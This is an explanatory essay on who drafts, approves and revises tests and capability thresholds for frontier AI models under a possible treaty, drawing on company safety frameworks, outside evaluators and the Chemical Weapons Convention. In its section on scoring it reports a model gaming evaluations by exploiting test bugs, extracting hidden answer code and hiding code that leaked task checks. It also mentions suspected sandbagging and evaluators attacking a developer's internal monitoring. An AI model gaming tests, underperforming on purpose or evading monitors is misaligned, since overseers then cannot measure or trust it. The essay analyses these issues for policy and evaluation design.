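# Who decides the tests and capability thresholds in a multinational regime for testing frontier AI models

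## What has to be decided, and who can decide it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Developers and government institutes test such models, often before release, for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Once several states agree that no company may release a model without such a test, they have to settle who writes the test, who approves it, which result counts as dangerous and how to revise all of this as models improve. States have answered comparable questions in different ways for chemicals, nuclear material, ozone-depleting gases and the safety of ships.

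International authority over AI testing is still mostly at the proposal stage. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. Two months later ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined several governments in a "Paris call" and promised to allow some independent testing of their models. The United States and China had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* describes the text as non-binding. Ahead of a UN General Assembly meeting on AI planned for 15 December, Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*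 still listed the power to enforce rules as an unsettled question, and the binding duties it mentions come from California law and the EU's AI Act. So at the start of December 2026 the European Union had binding rules for developers within its own market, but no worldwide body appears to have had binding power over frontier model tests.

### Nine decisions behind one test

In a hypothetical regime, twenty states agree that no company on their territory may release a frontier model until an international secretariat, the permanent staff of a new body, has tested whether the model can attack a computer network unaided. Two of the twenty host nearly all the companies that build such models.

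The states first decide which risks to test for. If they choose large-scale cyberattacks and leave out biological weapons, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen can pass without anyone testing it for that ability.

Then they define the ability. "Attack a network" could mean finding one unknown software flaw or carrying out an entire break-in. They choose the entire break-in, so the model must start from an ordinary employee's login and gain control of every machine in a company's network with no human help. This definition leaves out a model that cannot finish the job alone but makes a mediocre hacker ten times as fast, which may well be the more immediate danger.

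Next comes the test specification, which describes what the test measures and under which conditions, but doesn't include the questions themselves. In the example, it calls for simulated company networks of about fifty machines, with current commercial software, automatic defences switched on and a 48-hour limit. Someone also has to decide whether to test the model with its refusals in place, as customers will get it, or with them removed, as a thief might run it.

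The test items are the actual tasks, in this case twenty particular networks, each with its own planted weaknesses. The secretariat keeps them secret because a developer that obtained them could train its model on them, perhaps even to fail them, since a high score delays release. But governments must then accept the result of a test they have not seen, and any official who has seen it could pass it to a company at home.

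Elicitation covers the tools, prompts, computing budget and number of attempts that testers give a model so that it shows its full ability. Here the model gets standard hacking software and ten attempts at each network. A developer in a hurry has reason to prefer a small computing budget, while a rival state has reason to prefer a large one. The scoring rule determines how the attempts are turned into a result. In this test, a network counts as taken if at least one of the ten attempts succeeds, but averaging over all attempts could make the same model look much less dangerous.

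The states must then set a capability threshold, which is the level of measured ability at which an agreed consequence follows. They put it at six networks out of twenty, and a developer whose model reaches six must hold the release until it has added safeguards. Testers can count the networks a model takes over, but choosing six as the threshold remains a political judgement about how much risk is too much. Governments have often used computing power as a substitute because, as Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, they tend to learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release. A limit on computing power can trigger scrutiny before training starts, but it picks out large models, and testers must still find out whether those models can take over a network.

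Suppose a model now takes seven networks. Someone has to declare that it has crossed the threshold, and that requires judgment, because the developer may claim that one network was faulty and the testers may suspect the model of holding back on others. According to Biometric Update, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The order raised questions about the evidence behind it and how anyone could review it. Those questions involved one government and a company in its own country, but between rival states they would be a diplomatic dispute. Proposals differ on who should have the power to decide. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would let an international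 network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, pause development, while Belfield describes regulators deciding on release based on independent tests.

The last decision is how to revise the test. A year later, new models take nineteen networks out of twenty, and the test no longer distinguishes strong models from stronger ones. The secretariat's staff could write harder networks, but if the threshold stays at six, a model will need more skill to reach it. The staff will then have loosened the rule without a vote by any state. Control over the test items therefore gives them some control over how strict the threshold is.

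### Who holds which right

A decision right is the recognised power to propose, draft, approve, block, apply or revise a rule or test. Different bodies can hold these powers. For example, the twenty states might let any member propose a new threshold number and have a panel of scientists draft it. The conference of all members would approve the draft by a two-thirds vote, but either host state could block it within ninety days. The secretariat would apply the number to each model it tests, and the conference would consider every three years whether to revise it.

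The conference has the strongest formal right in this arrangement, but the panel may matter more in practice, because delegates without technical staff of their own can do little except accept or refuse the figure they are given. The secretariat also has some discretion, since it decides what to do when a test crashes or gives an odd result.

Public debate tends to treat these powers as one. Many proposals call for an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to Lawfare, their proponents generally mean an institution that would ensure safe development, set and monitor safety standards, and spread the benefits of advanced AI. But setting standards and monitoring them are separate powers, and a government might willingly let an agency monitor standards while keeping the right to set them.

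### Where a rule sits in law

States also choose which kind of document each rule goes in. The treaty text is the agreement that governments sign and usually ratify at home, often through parliament. A technical annex is a part of the treaty that holds lists, numbers or procedures, and states can often change it more easily than the main text. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals are in such an annex, and member states have changed them. The secretariat's working documents rank below both and include manuals, test protocols and instructions to staff. A director-general, who leads the secretariat, may be able to rewrite these in a week. They impose no new duty on any state, but in the invented regime they specify the twenty networks and the number of attempts, which are a good part of what determines whether a model passes.

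It is hard to decide whether numerical thresholds belong in the text of a treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, includes them to make the draft concrete, but says that many are guesses that need further study. It adds that a real treaty would plausibly leave such details out, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with the details of nuclear inspections, which each country settles with the IAEA outside the treaty.

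The reason to keep them out is how treaties are amended. The default rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and amend treaties. Article 39 lets the parties amend a treaty by agreement. Article 40 entitles every party to be notified of a proposed amendment and to take part in deciding on it and negotiating it. Most importantly here, Article 40 also provides that, by default, an amendment does not bind an existing party that has not accepted it.

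Suppose that eighteen of the twenty states lower the threshold from six networks to four, and the two host states refuse. The new threshold applies among the eighteen, but the original treaty and its threshold of six still apply between any of them and a host state. A model that takes five networks then exceeds the threshold in the eighteen states, which build hardly any models, but not in the two host states, which build nearly all of them. A state that joins later becomes party to the amended treaty unless it declares otherwise, and the original treaty governs its dealings with the two host states.

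A smaller group of parties can also agree from the start to tighten the test only among themselves. Lawyers call this a modification, whereas an amendment is offered to all parties. According to the commentary *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, the distinction is clear in theory but hard to handle in practice. If the treaty has no rule on such agreements, Article 41 of the Convention allows them only if they leave the other parties' rights and duties intact and do not undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole.

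Article 40 applies "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", so states can write a simplified amendment procedure into the treaty that lets them change an annex without new ratification by every member. Without such a procedure, a number in an annex is subject to the same amendment rules as the rest of the treaty, because an annex is part of the treaty's text. With one, states consent once, at the beginning, to changes whose content they do not yet know. How much they will consent to in advance depends largely on the voting rule.

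The twenty states might end up with something like this:

| Decision | Who drafts | Who approves | Where the rule sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | Negotiating states | Every state, by ratification | Treaty text |
| Ability defined | Scientific panel | Conference, two thirds | Technical annex |
| Test specification | Scientific panel | Executive council | Technical annex |
| Test items | Secretariat | Director-general | Working documents, secret |
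| Elicitation | Secretariat with national institutes | Director-general | Working documents |
| Scoring rule | Scientific panel | Executive council | Technical annex |
| Threshold number | Scientific panel | Conference, two thirds; a host state may block | Technical annex |
| Verdict on a model | Secretariat | Executive council | A single decision, not a rule |
| Revision | The body that drafted the rule | The body that approved it | Procedure in the treaty text |

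The executive council is the smaller body of member states that makes decisions between meetings of the full membership. The IAEA calls this body the Board of Governors.

### Ways of counting votes

Consensus means adoption without a formal objection from any state present. It requires less than a unanimous vote in favour, since a delegate who dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. A qualified majority is a required share of votes above one half. If the share is two thirds and twenty states vote, fourteen must vote in favour.

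In weighted voting, members' votes count in proportion to some quantity, such as consumption, tonnage or computing power. If the two host states each had 40 per cent of the computing power, the other eighteen members would share 20 per cent and, under a simple majority rule, could decide a vote only when the hosts disagreed. If a change needed two thirds of the weight, either host could block it alone.

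A double majority requires a majority in each of two groups of members as well as overall. If one group were the two host states and the other were all the remaining states, each host would again have a veto, because a majority of two is two.

Under tacit acceptance, a change takes effect unless enough states object within a set period, say seven of the twenty within six months. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* provides a precedent for treating silence as consent. When a state attaches a reservation to a treaty, exempting itself from some provision, the other states normally count as having accepted the reservation if they don't object within twelve months.

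A recent UN vote shows how much an outcome can depend on the voting rule. In November 2026 the United States and the European Union objected to a draft resolution on AI governance in a UN committee. The committee passed it on the 25th by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The 79 were 58 per cent of the votes for or against, enough for a simple majority, but a two-thirds rule would have required 91. Under consensus, the American objection alone would have blocked the draft, and a vote weighted by computing power might well have defeated it too. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so the states that lost could tolerate the result. They would probably not have accepted the same procedure for a rule that could keep their companies' models off the market.

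### The veto and what it costs

A state wants a veto over rules that bind it, but a veto also lets a rival block changes to those rules. A host state has reason to fear that others will define the capability or set the threshold to slow its companies and spare their own. Without some protection it may never join, and the regime would have little to test without the states that build the models. But the test in the example was out of date after a year. If a government's leading model would pass the old version and fail the new one, that government can block the update by withholding its agreement, and the secretariat will keep issuing passes that are less and less informative.

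Drafters have not found an easy solution. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let a technical body decide quickly, but any single member of an executive council could veto its decisions.

Relations between Washington and Beijing suggest why such drafts keep including vetoes. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump declared that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Yet his government had agreed with China in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Shortly before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sharing ways to test advanced systems, according to VOA's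 *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Afterwards he announced an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included even that. Sharing test methods is the easy part, because each government still makes all its own decisions.

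Other states could try to go ahead without the two. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr, in a commentary that PYMNTS summarises as *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and EU members open their combined markets only to companies that meet agreed safety requirements, including tests before deployment. This would get round a great power's veto over the rules, but the middle powers would still have to agree on a test among themselves.

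Four questions bring out how any regime has handled the problem, whether its subject is nerve agents or AI models:

1. Who may propose a change? If only governments may, the technical staff who first notice that a test has gone stale must find a government willing to raise it.
2. Who approves the change? The answer includes the voting rule, and whether approval binds every member or only those that accept.
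3. What can a single objector do? It may be able to stop the change for everybody, exempt itself, force a vote, or merely put its dissent on record.
4. How long does a change take? The honest measure runs from the formal proposal to the day the new rule binds, and the deadlines in a treaty may cover only part of that time.

The fourth question matters more for AI than it did for most older subjects of regulation. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. If the invented regime's conference meets once a year and members then have six months to object, a proposal that just misses one meeting takes about eighteen months to become binding. By then, companies will probably be submitting models that the proposal's drafters never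 saw.

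## Who sets the tests now, and how test design changes the result

Today the companies that build frontier models make most of these nine decisions themselves, although the EU's AI Act gives regulators some power over them. The companies define dangerous capability levels, and the precautions each level calls for, in policies generally called safety frameworks. A company can usually rewrite its framework without anyone else's approval.

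### Companies as judges of their own models

In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Critical is the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which places a model at Critical in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. Neither condition contains a number, so somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how good the defences must be.

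OpenAI tested its own flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and decided whether it had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Among other tests, OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 per cent. A perfect score can mean that a model is very capable or that its training data included the answers, which researchers call contamination. Because OpenAI was worried about contamination, it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it.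 OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later with stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

So OpenAI alone had defined the threshold, replaced a test it no longer trusted, given the verdict and judged its own safeguards sufficient. It was not necessarily lenient with itself, since it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards could stop legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity. But no outsider appears to have had a formal right to demand a different test or overrule the verdict. OpenAI also controls revisions to its tests. On 22 September, less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers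 intend, and added Astra's results on the new versions.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes between chemical and biological danger from known weapons (CB-1) and from novel ones (CB-2). hugobowne's *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, lists CB-1 as probably crossed. Anthropic still considered catastrophic risk low, but it relied partly on judgement because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the concrete tests. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, the company concluded that the model had not reached CB-2 because it could not replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team would need to design and use a new weapon. MCNAIR's outside review of the public evidence highlighted how much that conclusion depends on tests that people have to run. Such tests would be slow for an international secretariat to repeat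 across many models.

Anthropic has also reworded CB-2, a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and it may be one, but a model that greatly helps a moderately resourced team without replacing a world-leading specialist would seem to meet the old wording and not the new. The label would matter under a treaty, because a secretariat might be free to clarify a threshold on its own while an amendment needed a vote.

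The verdict on a new model sometimes rests partly on the verdict on an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a public report on the company's tests of that model, concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. This saves work, but any mistake in the older verdict carries over to the newer model.

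### What outside evaluators may do

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks whether they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. Kumari's *US AI accord* explains that the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to meet regularly and set standards among themselves. The companies therefore keep the right to draft and approve tests and choose the outsiders who check their work.

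The US government has so far taken a modest role. After an executive order in June, companies might have to allow up to 30 days for government access before a release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Crowell & Moring describe that scheme as voluntary too. On 4 October, the president announced a new interagency "Super Intelligence Force". It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

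Outside evaluators have better access than they used to, but the terms vary by contract. Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is on a lower tier and needs approval to publish.

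OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It presented them as support for its commitments under the accord, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics doubt that the agreements provide it. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and it conceded that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that such arrangements have no standards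 yet and that it expects to deepen them.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes, are a careful compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

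Evaluators can also have financial ties to the companies they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

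Evaluators can still publish findings that embarrass a company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, reported that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring after attacking it for three weeks. However, none of these arrangements appears to let an evaluator stop a release or change a threshold. An evaluator that disagrees can record its dissent, subject to any limits in its contract.

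### Three scores for one model

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much the scoring rule can affect a result. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for ten hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

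GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same basic software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

How testers count cheating can change a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 30 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds in three of ten attempts, so 30 hours is beyond its horizon. If the testers discard the cheating runs, it succeeds in three of six, and its horizon is exactly 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds in seven of ten, and 30 hours is well within its horizon.

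METR's real figures differ far more. Suppose that a treaty had set its threshold at a horizon of 40 hours, and that a model above it could not go on sale without extra safeguards:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Verdict at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
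| Success | Over 270 hours | – | Above |

The model, tasks and runs are the same in every row, so whoever wrote the scoring rule would have decided whether OpenAI could sell the model.

Each treatment can be defended. A model that steals the expected answer has not shown that it can write the program, so its maker can fairly ask that the run count as a failure. But the model has shown that it can get at something its testers meant to hide, and a rival government could argue that a test for dangerous hacking ability should count that. The case for discarding the runs is that it looks neutral, but doing so left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. As a result, the interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

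Even if the parties agreed on how to count cheating, the verdict would depend on which end of the interval the treaty used. A cautious treaty might hold back any model whose interval reaches 40 hours. That would include GPT-5.6 Sol even with cheating counted as failure, because the upper end of that interval is exactly 40 hours. A treaty that required strong evidence of danger might use the lower end, which would clear the model even with the cheating runs discarded, since 13 hours is below the threshold. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so whoever writes the test specification affects the result before anyone scores a run.

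METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, which is AI's ability to speed up AI development. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That seems sensible for a non-profit advising the public, but a rival government would be unlikely to accept a judgment based partly on the developer's own scores. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

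### Tools and repeated attempts

Elicitation can change a score as much as the treatment of cheating can. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model sees and remembers. On the same day Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. If a treaty set a threshold of 80 per cent, the choice of harness would determine whether Astra crossed it.

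The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent figure to compare models, because the standard harness favours no provider. A safety test is meant to assess danger, and the higher figure is the better measure of that danger if a company sells its model with the better tools or a thief could build something like them. But testing with each company's own tools means that each model takes a different test, and a developer can lower its score by withholding its best tools from the testers. The states would have to choose between a fair comparison and an estimate of the worst case, and the estimate would require developers to hand over their tools.

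The result also depends on how often a model must succeed over repeated attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by having them attack a simulated network. One model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, and a version saved later in its development succeeded in 6 of 10. Under the invented regime's rule that one success in ten is enough, both versions would count as having the dangerous ability. If the rule required success in half the runs, only the later version would.

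Ten runs is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would have three successes or fewer in about 17 per cent of such batches, and would then escape a rule of one half by luck. With a rule of one success, the number of attempts matters most. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent has about a 66 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 97 per cent chance in ten. A developer that persuades the secretariat to cut the attempts from ten to three, perhaps to save computing costs, makes the test much easier to escape without changing the threshold.

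Even a precise rule does not guarantee that a test's result will hold outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a single model to whole systems and groups of agents adds sources of variation. Governments may therefore find it easiest to dispute the results of the realistic tests they most want.

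### How quickly a test wears out

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them when the test appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer tell strong models apart. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, having found errors in 42 per cent of the problems across FrontierMath. But the corrections can hardly explain most of the rise. If changing a test under a treaty took eighteen months, a test adopted in July 2025 would still have been in use well after the best models could solve nearly all of it.

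In February 2026 an OpenAI audit found two flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. Some of the problems had appeared in frontier models' training data, which pushes scores up. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6 per cent of the test, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, which pushes scores down. The faulty problems it found therefore make up about 16 per cent of the whole test. If a treaty had set a threshold at 90 per cent, a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored below it.

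Developers can contaminate a test by accident. Anthropic first reported that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on only the public training problems of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. It later corrected this in the change log of its *System Card* (2025) to say that it had also mixed the public test problems into the training data. The published scores remained valid because they came from a semi-private set on which Anthropic had not trained.

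### Who may see the questions

A government that insists on approving test items also learns what they are, and a company in that country could then use them to train its model to fail. This contamination would not produce the usual warning sign, a suspiciously high score. Testers could still look for it by comparing results on old and new items. A model that fails to take over networks used in earlier tests but takes over new ones of equal difficulty was probably trained on the old ones. Testers would need a steady supply of new items, and someone would have to confirm that they were as difficult as the old ones.

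A good test question about how to make a pathogen deadlier, together with its marking key, is in effect a set of instructions for weapon-makers, and every government that receives a copy is another place it can leak from. Test records can be just as sensitive. When Astra found two unknown flaws during OpenAI's evaluation, the company began reporting them to the software's maintainers. An international secretariat would need a rule for handling such discoveries, since any member state that saw the record before the flaws were fixed would have a working attack.

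Usually, states approve the specification and perhaps some sample items, while a small group of technical staff writes and holds the items used in the real tests. This arrangement greatly reduces the number of people who can leak an item, and it lets the group replace items without calling a conference. However, the states then have to trust the group on several points they cannot easily check.

Anyone who cannot see the items in a closed test must trust that they match the specification. Even if they do, two sets of simulated networks can fit the same description and differ greatly in difficulty. Secrecy also makes honest errors harder to find. OpenAI could find the faulty checks in SWE-bench because it could read them, but far fewer people can read a closed test. A few security-cleared experts from several countries could inspect the items for everyone else, although each of them could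 also leak the items.

The group must also keep its computers secure. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key it held for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A body that held the tests for every frontier model would attract more determined attackers, probably including some from its own member states.

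Even a group that keeps its test items secret has to show them to the model. METR accessed GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, a connection that sends each task to computers the developer controls. Unless the developer has agreed not to keep or read that traffic, and honors the agreement, it can collect the items as they arrive. The secretariat could instead run the model on its own machines, but the developer would then have to trust it with a copy of its most valuable product, and the developer's government may well refuse to allow that. The model could also leak information about the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's hidden checks.

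Cryptography can solve a small part of the problem. Before a test, the group could publish a digital fingerprint of the items, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. When the group later retires and releases the items, every state could confirm that they are the original ones and that nobody swapped in harder ones for a rival's model. But states could not tell from the fingerprint whether the items were fair or had leaked, and items about weapons may never be safe to release. For those items, each host state would have to rely on a handful of people, perhaps including citizens of a rival state, and could not check their work without learning the items itself.

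## Changing the lists of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of dangerous chemicals are public, and a chemist who knows a molecule's structure can check whether it is listed. The Convention's 193 member states therefore avoid much of the secrecy and statistical doubt involved in testing an AI model, but they still have to agree on new entries when somebody develops a new poison. They first did so in 2019, although many of them accused one member, Russia, of having used the poison being added.

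The Convention took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements it. All member states sit in the OPCW's Conference, which normally meets once a year, and 41 of them sit in its Executive Council. A Technical Secretariat under a Director-General runs the inspections.

### A ban wider than its lists

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only if their types and quantities fit the purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion.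 It also covers toxic chemicals that have not been invented yet, as soon as someone makes them for use as weapons.

The condition about type and quantity lets outsiders check a government's stated purpose without having to know its intentions. A government could plausibly make a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but one that makes twenty tonnes has a weapons programme.

The Convention's Annex on Chemicals contains three lists of chemicals, called schedules, "for the application of verification measures" (Article II). The schedules determine how closely the OPCW monitors a chemical, but leaving a chemical off them does not make it a lawful weapon. For example, Schedule 1 names only two toxins, including ricin, but OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the general definition of a chemical weapon also covers toxins.

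The schedules differ mainly in how much civilian use their chemicals have. *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a leaflet from Malaysia's occupational safety department (DOSH), describes Schedule 1 as chemical weapons and high-risk precursors (ingredients for making the final agent) with little or no industrial use, and Schedule 2 as chemicals with some industrial use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

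States have the strictest duties for Schedule 1 chemicals. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state may work with these chemicals at one small production site, one site for protective purposes and any number of sites for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. It must declare each site, report on it every year, notify the secretariat of transfers to other states and admit inspectors.

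States considering a chemical for Schedule 1 must take account of three criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. The first is whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon. The second is whether it otherwise poses a high risk to the treaty because it closely resembles a chemical already on Schedule 1, has the toxicity and other properties that would make it usable as a weapon, or is an ingredient in the last step of making a Schedule 1 agent. The third, in the copy of the annex hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, is whether it has little or no permitted use.

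For Schedule 2, Acts Online's *Annex on Chemicals* requires only that the risk be "significant". None of these criteria contains a number, so chemists can disagree in good faith about whether a risk is high or merely significant. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level is just as open to interpretation, but OpenAI alone interprets it, while the convention's member states decide what "high risk" means.

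### Approval by silence

Amending the main text of the Convention is close to impossible. Under *Article XV Amendments*, a special conference can meet only if a third of the members support considering an amendment. At that conference, a majority of all members must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. While diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, de Guttry warned in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (1991) that the draft of this rule gave each state a veto.

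Administrative or technical changes to the annexes can go through a faster, simplified amendment procedure, which negotiators created so that the rules could keep up with research in chemistry. All changes to the Annex on Chemicals must use this procedure. That annex also contains the criteria for Schedule 1, so states could change the standard for listing a chemical by the same procedure they use to add one.

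A member state sends a proposed change to the Director-General, who forwards it to all members and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The Executive Council must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of the proposal. Members then have another 90 days to object, and if none does, the Council's recommendation stands. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

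A change to the schedules applies to all members at once, unlike an amendment under the Vienna Convention's default rules, and no member can exempt itself. De Guttry saw this as a departure from the classical principle that a treaty changes only with the consent of all its parties, and noted that a state could still withdraw if it thought a change endangered its supreme interests.

Only member states can propose changes to the lists. De Guttry had suggested giving the secretariat or its Director-General the same right, but the final treaty left this out. If OPCW staff notice a gap in the lists, they have to find a government willing to propose a new entry.

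A single objection stops a proposed change from being approved by silence and sends the matter to the next session of the Conference, which must treat it as a question of substance. The 1991 draft left the required number of objectors blank, and the negotiators later settled on one. Some other treaties let a change through despite a few objections.

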